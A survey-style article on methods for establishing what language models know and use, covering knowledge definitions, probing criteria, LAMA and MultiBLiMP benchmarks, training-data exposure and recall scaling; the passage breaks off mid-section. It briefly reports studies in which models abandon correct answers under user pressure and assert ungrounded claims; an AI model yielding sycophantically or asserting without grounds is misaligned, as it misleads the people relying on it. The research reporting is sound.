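# How to establish what a language model should know and what it uses

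## Knowing, being expected to know, and using

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and many people use these models as a source of facts. When a model gives a wrong answer, it may never have learned the fact in training, the question may not have elicited the fact, or something else in the prompt may have outweighed it. A right answer can also come from a guess or a superficial clue. Researchers have developed diagnostic methods to separate these cases. Testers start with expected knowledge, the facts or rules they assume the model should have, and then look for the point at which the model falls short. Their conclusions depend heavily on what they mean by "know", "represent" and "use", and researchers disagree on how to define these words.

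### From prompt to answer

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer has two parts (Budding, 2025, *What Do Large Language Models Know?*). An attention mechanism draws in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, reworks each vector and seems to add relevant associations to it. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer.

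The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the last token's final hidden state, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities. After the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the token that begins "Canberra" should score highly, and the token that begins "Sydney" may score nearly as high. A decoding rule picks one token, either the most likely one (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same throughout. The knowledge they hold is called parametric knowledge, to distinguish it from information in the prompt.

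Because each token constrains the ones after it, the start of an answer matters a great deal. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured how widely Llama-3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, spread its probability across possible tokens at each position in its answers to trivia questions. The spread was greatest at the first token and dropped sharply afterwards. The first token's spread alone separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer, so much of what distinguishes a right answer like Canberra from a wrong one like Sydney is already present in the probabilities for the first token.

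### One fact, five questions

A tester can ask five questions about the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia: Should the model know it? Does the model encode it? Can the model recall it? Does the model say it? Does the model's answer depend on it? A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next.

Almost everyone would agree that a general-purpose model should know the capital of Australia, which is a stable fact that appears in many documents. Other questions have answers that a model can't be expected to have memorized. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that states "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data. The model's fault is asserting something without grounds, and it would be odd to fault it for not knowing the delivery date.

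It is harder to establish whether a model encodes a fact, meaning that some stated test finds the fact in it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that needs no access to a model's internals. In one version, the model completes a Wikipedia passage that has been cut off just before the answer. For Canberra, the passage might be an account of Australian federation that breaks off before the city's name. In the other version, a question about the fact replaces the passage's last sentence. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses are right in either version. The frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested. By this test, they do not encode the remaining 2–5%, which a tester might reasonably expect them to know.

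Recalling a fact is harder than completing it in context, because the model no longer has the helpful passage. Calderon and colleagues give the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A model may complete the relevant sentence in context, and may even say where Oasis first played, but fail to name the band when given the club. Without "thinking" (writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer), the same frontier models could not recall 25–33% of the facts. With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but did not directly know.

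Sok and colleagues found a similar gap with a different method. They supplied only the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors that 16 open models made on English questions. Random first tokens lowered accuracy, as did plausible but wrong ones in checks on Llama-3.1. A correct first token gives away part of the answer (the opening letters of "Canberra" rule out Sydney and Melbourne), so a correction alone does not prove that the model had learned the fact. It is better evidence that the models also answered most of the corrected questions without the supplied token when they could reason first.

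A model can recall a fact and still give a different answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes a reasoning trace in which a model states that Athens is the capital of Greece, wavers, and finally answers Thessaloniki. Pressure from a user can have the same effect. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) first recorded whether a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, then challenged its answer, for instance by claiming that most people disagreed. On one set of English questions, Qwen 2.5 7B initially answered 70% correctly, then abandoned 64% of those correct answers. In Japanese, it initially answered 60% correctly and abandoned only 10% of those answers. Some of the abandoned answers may have been lucky guesses, which this design counts as correct, but guessing would hardly explain so wide a gap between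 two languages with fairly similar starting accuracy.

The last question is whether the model's answer depends on the fact. A model that followed the rule "the capital is the largest city" would be right about France and wrong about Australia, and a test covering only France would not reveal this. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) discuss the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model may complete with "Sweden" because it has memorised the author's birthplace or because the name looks Swedish. In the second case, the answer is correct but does not depend on the fact. To isolate answers of this kind, they gave models prompts about invented people, for whom there was no fact to memorise. They still collected 8,352 completions from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, that were consistent across rewordings of the prompt and fitted a known superficial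 cue.

### What counts as knowing

Much of the research on facts in language models has used a very thin definition of knowledge, under which a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is ___". But the same model may answer Berlin there and Hamburg when the sentence is reworded. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) looked for better definitions in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. They adapted five to language models and asked philosophers and computer scientists how far they agreed with an informal version of each. In the table, "agree" means 4 or 5 on a five-point scale and "disagree" means 1 or 2.

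| Definition | A model knows a statement if… | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | it is true, and the model has high confidence in it and in everything that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | it is true, the model has high confidence in it, and there is a rationale for it that people can at least partly interpret | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
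| Sui generis (knowledge as a basic notion) | it is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Virtue | it is true, the model has high confidence in it, and only an aim at truth brought that confidence about | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Predictive | the model probably meets the true-belief test for it and for its relevant consequences | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

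Some 54% of the philosophers said language models don't have knowledge now and 11% said they do, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. When asked whether models could have knowledge in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The groups were small. Of the 105 respondents (the abstract rounds to 100), about 53 called themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists, and all were volunteers whom the team reached through mailing lists and personal contacts. The informal wording also left out the clause about what follows from a belief, so the philosophers who rejected "true belief" rejected something weaker than the definition in the table. The survey is decent evidence that experts disagree, but it only weakly indicates which definition they would settle on after reading the full versions.

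The same answers can count as knowledge under one definition but not another. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the true-belief definition. When asked to explain step by step, it soundly explained why platypuses are mammals despite laying eggs, which satisfies the justified version. It also passes the predictive version, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time.

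*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) includes the output of a small model that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, but also calls it the country's largest city and says it is on the northern coast and has over three million people. These additional claims are all false, but they don't contradict the statement that Canberra is the capital, and the truth about its size and position doesn't follow from that statement. The output therefore doesn't violate even the strict true-belief definition. Someone who feels that the model doesn't really know about Canberra would need to require that it also get related facts right, and to specify which ones.

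None of the blank-filling tests shows what caused an answer. Budding addresses this with the philosopher Martin Davies's (1990) account of tacit knowledge, which falls between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge if it stores a rule in a form that it looks up, as a database does. It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, regardless of its internal workings. Conformity is easy to achieve, since a network that tells cats from dogs conforms to a rule about pointy and floppy ears and perhaps equally well to one about the shape of pupils. Tacit knowledge requires some internal structure that implements the rule, but the system need not store the rule as a readable statement.

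Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Inputs that concern the same fact must share some internal property that lets the system treat them alike. The main condition, causal systematicity, requires a common internal factor that helps to cause all the answers that depend on that fact. If a model has tacit knowledge that Canberra is the capital, one mechanism helps to produce the right answer to "The capital of Australia is", to a paraphrase, and to a question about where the federal parliament sits. A model that had memorised each sentence separately might give identical answers. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change something inside the model. Editing a shared mechanism should change all the related answers, while editing one memorised sentence should change only that answer.

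Davies doubted that neural networks could qualify. In a network, the pattern of activity for "coffee" varies with the words around it, so sentences about coffee have no identical property in common. Budding replies that similarity is enough, since transformers place inputs with similar meanings close together and appear to process them in similar ways. Her main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited one stored association, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and found that answers to paraphrases mostly changed with it while unrelated answers mostly did not. She reasonably calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes changed unrelated answers or failed to change related ones, and Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits at other places in the network worked about as well, which makes it doubtful that the experiment located the mechanism.

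*The Polite Liar* denies that language models have knowledge in the human sense and proposes instead to judge their outputs as knowledge claims, by whether the system had grounds for them. This standard is workable for deciding how far to trust an answer. It is less help in deciding what to repair, because two models can make the same well-supported claim about Canberra for different internal reasons, and only one may still make it when the question is reworded.

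### What counts as representing

When diagnosing a model, researchers often make a smaller claim than that it knows something. They may say that a particular hidden state represents the country in the question, or represents a word as a noun. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for such claims. The criteria apply to the pattern of hidden states that a model produces at one place in the network over all the inputs of a task.

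The first criterion is information: the pattern must carry information about the property. In the usual mathematical form, if Z is the property and h the hidden state, the information is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is available. If the hidden state settles which country a question concerns, the second term is zero and the information is as large as it can be. In practice researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict the property from hidden states.

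Finding that a hidden state carries information about something is weak evidence that the model represents it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without any system that represents it, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the same worry about probes, since correlations are easy to find. Harding's second criterion, use, is meant to address this by requiring that the model use the information to perform the task. If a researcher reduces that information and leaves the hidden state otherwise unchanged, performance should get worse. The two criteria correspond fairly closely to the questions of whether a model encodes a fact and whether its answer depends on it.

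The third criterion is that the hidden state must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding includes it because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. In her example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

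Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts criteria similar to the first two but rejects the third. He argues that whether a representation leads to success depends on the procedure that uses it. A traveller who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that has only the highways right. Because accurate representations can lead to failure and inaccurate ones to success, he concludes that misrepresentation by itself explains nothing and does not belong in a test for representation.

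The objection seems right about the test, though Harding's position can accommodate some of it, since she offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are strictly necessary. The possibility of error is still useful for diagnosis. If a model wrongly answers "Sydney", a hidden state may have represented the wrong city, or it may have represented the right one and later layers mishandled it. Yetman's map examples need the same distinction between a bad map and a bad use of a good one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives misrepresentation this modest role in a small network that compares pairs of items. The network internally treats two inputs as the same when they differ, which helps explain why it outputs the wrong label.

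### Who decides what a model should know

The tester has to decide which facts a model should know, because nothing inside the model marks them. The tester also chooses how to word the questions, which answers to accept and how many successes are enough. Each of these decisions can change the result.

Some scoring choices make a model look ignorant. Yetman notes that a colour-naming test by Patel and Pavlick (2022) required an exact match with the answer key, so a model that answered "wine" for a shade listed as "dark red" would have been marked wrong. Requiring more correct answers has a similar effect. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions about the fact. They do this deliberately, because one success shows that the fact is there, whereas knowledge should survive rewording. But the rule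 alone creates a gap between the two measures. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each item would pass at least one of two 99% of the time and all four only 66% of the time. Real items about one fact are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. The rule also cannot explain their finding that rare facts trail popular ones by only a few points in encoding but often by more than 25 points in recall.

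Other choices overstate what the model knows. A widely used set of "known" facts for GPT-2 XL contains 1,209 items that the model completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that the model probably relied on a superficial cue for 510 of them, and that another 365 were about subjects so obscure that it had probably never memorised the fact. Earlier studies had used this set to work out where models store facts. When Saynova and colleagues separated exact recall from guesses and cue-driven answers, the results about which parts of the network matter differed between them. Counting every correct completion as knowledge had therefore made both the score and the findings about the network's internals harder to interpret.

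A mistaken expectation can also lead to the wrong remedy. In the experiment by Pokharel and Agrawal, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer under pressure in about 65% of trials on one set of questions. A tester who assumed that the model knew all the answers would conclude that it gives way to users too easily and would train it to keep its answers under pressure. But the model abandoned a wrong answer in 41% of all trials and a correct one in only 23%. In the 41% of trials where its first answer was wrong, the training would teach it to keep wrong answers.

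## Setting the standard from outside the model: reference facts, human judgements and training data

A tester can use several sources outside the model to decide what it should know. A database supplies right answers, people's judgements supply the rules of a language, and the training text shows what the model had a chance to learn. These sources can set different standards for the same item, since a database may contain a correct answer that the training text barely mentions.

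### Reference facts

Databases such as Wikidata store facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, for example (Dante, born-in, Florence). Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned such triples into a test called LAMA. They wrote one sentence template by hand for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", inserted the subject and left the object blank. Each model ranked about 21,000 candidate tokens and counted as knowing the fact only if it ranked the reference answer first. The team used only single-token objects, because scoring longer answers would have required further choices about decoding.

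The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 Wikidata facts about 41 relations. BERT-large, a 2018 model trained to fill in missing words, got 32.3% of them right, while always guessing the most common object for each relation would have got 22.0%. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as capitals, but 24.3% on many-to-many relations such as diplomatic ties. Some of its errors are hard to call ignorance. It completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs", while the reference answer was "dog", and it assigned the Australian politician Gordon Scholes to "Labour", while the database has "Labor".

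Petroni and colleagues argued that their score was a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because a different template might draw out more answers. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested how far other templates could raise that bound. They collected new templates from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object, and made others by translating existing templates into German and back. For BERT-base, a smaller version of the model, choosing the best single template for each relation raised accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of templates raised it to 39.6%. Small edits sometimes had large effects. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in a template about sports positions raised accuracy on that relation by 23 points, and replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y" raised it by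 60 points on the religion relation.

Part of the overall gain may not reflect extra knowledge. Jiang and colleagues tuned the weights on other facts about the same relations, which could favour templates that push the model towards common answers. For example, more than half of the native-language answers in the test are French. When they gave every distinct answer equal weight, so that French counted no more than any other language, the combination raised BERT-base's score only from 22.8% to 26.6%.

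The lower-bound argument also depends on right answers coming from knowledge, but many LAMA items are easy to guess. Examples include the location of the London Jazz Festival and the native language of a person whose name gives it away. *E-BERT* (2019) introduced a filter for such cases. For the French actor Jean Marais, the filter prompts BERT for the language in which "Jean" is a common name, then does the same for "Marais". If BERT answers French for either name, the filter deletes the question about his native language, because a right answer would be poor evidence that BERT knows anything about him. The remaining facts form a harder subset called LAMA-UHN, for "UnHelpful Names".

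Scores fall noticeably on the subset. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists results for several models given extra training on structured facts. On the Wikidata part, CoLAKE drops from 28.8% to 20.4% and K-Adapter from 29.1% to 23.0%. The drop does not measure how often the models were guessing, though, because a model that recognises "Jean" as a French name may also have memorised where Marais came from, and the filter deletes that fact either way.

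Poor wording thus lowers a LAMA score and guessable names raise it, and the two errors may not cancel. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that BERT's accuracy also drops steeply when testers add irrelevant statements or a negation to the prompt. The reference facts stay the same in all these variants, so a LAMA score describes a model combined with a set of templates.

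### Human judgements of grammar

For the rules of a language, the standard comes from speakers and from the linguists who annotate what speakers write. The usual test item is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small change that makes one of them ungrammatical:

- The points system *acts* as a guide to sort out the best candidates.
- The points system *act* as a guide to sort out the best candidates.

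The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For a model that predicts text from left to right, the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token t | tokens before t).

The comparison has to stay within a pair because a sentence's probability depends on more than its grammar. A long, correct sentence about an obscure subject will usually be less probable than a short, faulty one about the weather. Within a pair, length and subject matter are nearly the same, so most of the difference in probability should come from the grammar. A model with no knowledge of the rule would pass about half the time.

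Warstadt and colleagues (2020) assembled BLiMP, a large collection of such pairs for English. Its successor, MultiBLiMP, has 121,305 pairs in 101 languages, generated automatically from annotated text. It covers only agreement, mostly between subjects and verbs.

A tester could also ask the model which sentence is correct. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, October 2026) compared the two methods on MultiBLiMP. It tested base models, which have only learned to predict text, and post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. In the question version, the model saw both sentences and had to reply "1" or "2". The table gives the average accuracy over all languages for the largest model tested in each family.

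| Model | Base, by probability | Post-trained, by probability | Post-trained, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 84.2% | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 85.6% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 80.9% | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 80.4% | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 83.5% | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 76.7% | 74.6% | 54.8% |
| Average | 81.9% | 78.3% | 69.6% |

Post-trained models scored nearly nine points higher on average when Chen and Jumelet compared the probabilities of sentences than when they asked the models about grammar. The gap was largest for Llama 3 and TinyAya, which did little better than chance on the question even though their probabilities clearly favoured the grammatical sentences. Hu and Levy (2023) had earlier suggested that such gaps arise because answering a question about grammar requires a model to follow instructions as well as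 know the grammar, and it can fail at either.

Gemma 4 is the exception, and its results make it hard to treat probability as the true measure of grammatical knowledge. Its post-trained version did six points better when asked. Chen and Jumelet interpret the drop from the first column to the second as damage to grammatical competence from post-training. In Gemma 4, 14.5% of all items went from right to wrong and only 2.9% from wrong to right, and the base model's preference had mostly been weaker on the lost items. But the post-trained model answered 82.3% of the questions correctly, so at least some of the "lost" grammar must still be available to it. Chen and Jumelet also scored base models on plain text and post-trained models on text in a chat format, which may account for some of the drop.

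Accuracy varies far more between languages than between methods. Measured by probability, the post-trained models averaged 94.5% in the seven languages with the most text in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and 62.5% in the 36 languages with the least. Some of that gap comes from the test, because accuracy rose when each sentence was preceded by a short statement such as "This is a sentence in German", written in that language, especially for languages with little web text. But the 36 languages also include Gothic, which died out centuries ago. An annotated corpus can show which Gothic sentence is correct, but whether a model should know Gothic agreement depends on how much Gothic was in its training data.

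### Exposure in training

Kandpal and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's accuracy on questions about an entity correlates strongly with the number of training documents that mention it. Later studies have traced individual facts through open training text, but most leading commercial models are trained on text that outsiders cannot inspect.

Even counting mentions is difficult. A search for "Buffalo" finds the city, the animal and the American football team, but misses passages that call the team "the Bills" or just "the team". Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *LMEnt* by labelling mentions throughout English Wikipedia with the entity they refer to. They used the site's own links, software that matches names to entities, and software that does the same for pronouns and descriptions. They trained 12 models of up to one billion parameters on the labelled corpus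 and saved thousands of intermediate versions, so that researchers can look up when a fact appeared in training and test the model before and after that point.

The best predictor of a right answer was the number of passages in which the subject and the answer appear together. It did better than counts of either one alone or Wikipedia page views, a common stand-in for popularity. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, Gottesman and colleagues report 7.4% accuracy overall but 66% when the subject and answer often appear together. How the passages mention the entities may also matter. Among facts with more than a thousand shared passages, the ones the model got right had a larger share of passages that named both entities outright. This is a correlation, and the team did not rewrite any passages to test it.

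Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, also trained eight models on Wikipedia, using four architectures. For each fact, they counted the sentences that mention both halves of it. They tested recall by multiple choice, turning each possible answer into a statement and checking which statement the model gave the highest probability. The eight models scored 79–89% on facts with at least 1,024 matching sentences and 26–33% on the rest. The curve they fitted to these data implies that their best model answers 12% of questions correctly with no matching sentences and about half with a hundred. The 12% presumably reflects some combination of lucky guesses, inference from related facts and mentions that the count missed.

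The two studies disagree about whether size helps with rare facts. In Christoph and colleagues' experiment, the larger models did better on rare facts and no better on common ones. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, going from 170 million to one billion parameters helped with facts that had at least 100 shared passages but made little difference for facts that had fewer. The test format could explain the disagreement. Christoph and colleagues used a multiple-choice test, which can detect a slight preference for the right answer, while Gottesman and colleagues' models had to produce the answer.

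### A law for recall

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put model size and exposure into a single formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "health" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". An automated service checked each reference against catalogues of published work, and another model judged whether it was relevant. A reference's quality runs from 0 to 1 and is the product of the two scores. They fitted the law to 16 models that use all their parameters for every token, with sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion:

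quality = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

P is the number of parameters. The paper does not give its unit, but only billions yield sensible scores. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, an open catalogue, and is a proxy for how much text about the topic the training data contains. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The fitted values are a = 1.48, b = 0.46 and c = −5.19.

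For example, the largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and OpenAlex lists 1,222,665 works on climate change. The logarithms of 405 and 1,222,665 are 2.61 and 6.09, so the sum is 1.48 × 2.61 + 0.46 × 6.09 − 5.19 ≈ 1.47, and σ(1.47) ≈ 0.81. The same calculation gives the other predictions in this table.

| Topic (works in OpenAlex) | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
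|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1,222,665) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Malaria prevention (13,463) | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Because a is about three times b, making a model ten times larger has the same predicted effect as multiplying the literature on a topic by about 1,600. Even so, no model of realistic size would do well on the rarest topics. By the rounded coefficients, a model would need about 33 trillion parameters to reach a quality of 0.9 on rural school dropout (Smith and colleagues put it at roughly 50 trillion).

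The researchers motivate the formula by supposing that a model has to represent more facts than it has independent directions for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. For nearly random directions in N dimensions, the typical overlap between two facts is about 1/√N, so a larger model has less interference. More frequent facts leave a stronger signal, and the model recalls a fact when its signal exceeds the interference. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers say that the data are consistent with it without ruling out others.

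The law explains 60% of the variance across 384 averages, each covering up to ten references from one model on one topic. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18%. Because the averages leave out differences between references within a topic, the 60% is not the chance of predicting whether a model knows a given fact. The models also chose which references to list, presumably those easiest to recall, so a score of 0.58 on climate change does not mean that a model has a 58% chance of recalling any particular climate paper. Citation counts suggest that recall varies considerably within topics. The real papers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

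The other 40% is large enough to matter even for averages. Llama 3.1 8B had an overall quality of 0.32 and Qwen3 8B only 0.05, although the law predicts the same score for both. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.61 and 0.45. Training methods and data selection, which are not in the formula, probably explain much of these differences. Smith and colleagues tested only references in English, so it is unknown whether the law holds for birthplaces or chemical formulas.

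### From "it was in the data" to "the model should know it"

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a good test of how well exposure works as a standard for single facts. They followed OLMo-7B, a model with open training data, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Across all languages, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated strongly with the probability that the model recalled it (r = 0.93). To predict individual facts, they picked the frequency threshold in each language that best separated recalled facts from the others, and predicted that the model would know the facts above it. These predictions were right for 60% of facts in Spanish, 64% in French, 82% in English and 84% in Greek.

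Even the 82% is only slightly better than a tester could do without using frequency. OLMo recalled about 80% of the English facts, so a tester who assumed that it knew all of them would have been right almost as often. The near-perfect correlation comes from averaging over many facts, which removes the variation that matters when a tester wants to know why the model got a particular question wrong.

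The simplest reason a model may not know a fact that seems to be in its data is that the data never stated it. These studies count passages that mention both the subject and the answer, and a passage can mention Canberra and Australia without saying that one is the capital of the other. A model can also forget what it has learned. Gottesman and colleagues found that, between successive versions, their largest model forgot 5.2% of the facts whose subject and answer shared more than a thousand passages, and newly learned 8% of those with ten or fewer. Calderon and colleagues also found that a model that fails to recall a rare fact may still encode it.

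A fact's rarity in the training data doesn't show that the model can't know it, either. Liu and colleagues found 209 facts that OLMo recalled in Arabic although they fell below the Arabic threshold. They attribute most of these cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. In support, they show that the model's hidden states for the Arabic and English versions of a question are more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. Transfer probably does happen, but some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, because many of the cases involve relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion.

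Exposure is therefore most useful for suggesting why a model failed. If a model fails on a fact with thousands of supporting passages, it makes sense to look for a problem with the question or with retrieval. With only three passages, it is more likely that the model doesn't know the fact, and a tester would need separate evidence, such as a right answer to another wording, before concluding otherwise. The threshold between these cases differs from one setting to another. For OLMo, the best threshold was 108 documents in English, 12 in Spanish and 3,485 in Arabic.

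### Upper limits

A standard can also cover what a model should not know, and a correct answer then needs explaining. The most familiar limit is the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. If a model without access to search correctly names the winner of an election held after its published cutoff, either it guessed or the published date is wrong.

Published cutoffs are only a rough guide. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) estimated an "effective" cutoff for each source in the training data by checking which dated versions of the same documents, such as Wikipedia articles, the model predicted best. The effective cutoff often differed from the published one. This is partly because new collections of web pages contain a good deal of old material, and partly because developers' methods for removing duplicates miss near-copies, so several outdated versions of a page can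 remain. A tester should therefore not expect a model to know about everything up to its cutoff, especially events from the last few weeks before it, which few documents will have covered by then.

A role also limits what information a model should use. A model playing a character in a game may have information that the character lacks, and it should answer as the character would. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, October 2026) tested whether models do this. In a typical scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion then asks a character who speaks no Spanish what they said. The model can read Spanish and has the sentence in its prompt, but the character should not be able to answer.

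Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang measured the share of replies that mentioned their own scene's fact minus the share that mentioned the twin's:

net use = share naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact.

A model that guessed would mention both about equally often, so guesses cancel out. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, net use was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for speech the character could not hear.

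When Zhang asked these models separately whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Net use was still 68 points in the scenes where they answered correctly, so the models knew the character's limit but did not apply it when speaking as the character. The task is possible, since five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed at or below 9 points in the main conditions.

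Good behaviour in one prompt format did not always carry over to another. Gemma-4-31B's net use rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene's data. A tester who had used the first layout would have concluded that the model used only what the character could hear. The most reliable remedy was to filter the prompt to include only what the character could perceive, which reduced average net use in a related set of scenes from 61 points to zero.

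Filtering works here because the secret is in the prompt. A model that plays a character from 1900 has learned about the moon landing from its training data, and changing the prompt can't remove this information from its weights. The developer has to rely on the model to keep this information out of its answers. Ahn and colleagues (2024) built a test for whether characters answer with knowledge from after their own time.

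## Setting the standard from the model's own answers

A database or a training corpus can suggest that a model should know a fact, but the model may never have learned it. The model's own answers are more direct evidence of what it knows. If it answers correctly in one setting and fails in another, a tester can use the first answer as the standard and look for the reason it failed in the second. But if the first answer was a lucky guess, that standard is too high.

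### Asking the same question many times

A single answer is a poor standard, since a different prompt or random draw may produce another. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) on facts it doesn't know, so they first needed a more reliable way to identify those facts. They asked the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, questions about Wikidata facts, such as "Where is Paris located?"

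They asked the model each question using ten prompts with different sets of four worked examples. For every prompt they recorded the greedy answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories. The last column of the table gives the model's accuracy on each category after fine-tuning on other facts, with training stopped at its best point. The ranges cover five fine-tuning sets.

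| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all ten greedy answers are right | 24% | 95–99% |
| MaybeKnown | some greedy answers are right | 23% | 53–70% |
| WeaklyKnown | no greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | 17% | 7–14% |
| Unknown | no answer is right | 36% | 0.4–1.8% |

The last column is a good check on the sorting. Fine-tuning on other facts can't teach the model where the township of Benedict is, so a right answer to an Unknown question would mean that the ten prompts had failed to bring out something the model already knew. The model gave very few such answers. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten prompts, the model later answered more of the "unknown" questions correctly, so a tester who relies on a single prompt will probably overstate how much a model doesn't know.

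WeaklyKnown is the least reliable category, because one match among 160 draws is enough to place a question in it. A model with a 1% chance of guessing right on each draw would be right at least once on 80% of questions, if the draws were independent. One of the team's examples is a question about Scott McGrew's job. The greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and the draws included "musician" and the right answer, "journalist". The model could have had some faint knowledge of McGrew, or it could have been guessing common professions.

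A list of facts that a base model knows is a doubtful standard for a fine-tuned version of the same model, because fine-tuning can quickly make the list out of date. Gekhman and colleagues trained one copy of a model only on Unknown facts. The original model had answered every HighlyKnown test question correctly in all ten prompts. The fine-tuned copy answered 95.6% of them correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% after it had memorised all the new facts. The team attributes the drop to the model learning to give answers that its earlier knowledge didn't support. The study covers only one model, partly because sorting the questions took more than 15 million runs.

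### Ignorance, conflict and firm error

The Unknown category includes both models that answer at random and models that give the same wrong answer every time. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by looking at the whole distribution of a model's answers and identifying the most frequent answer, or answers if several tie. For a question with three options, this gives five statuses. In the examples, the options for the capital of Australia are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne.

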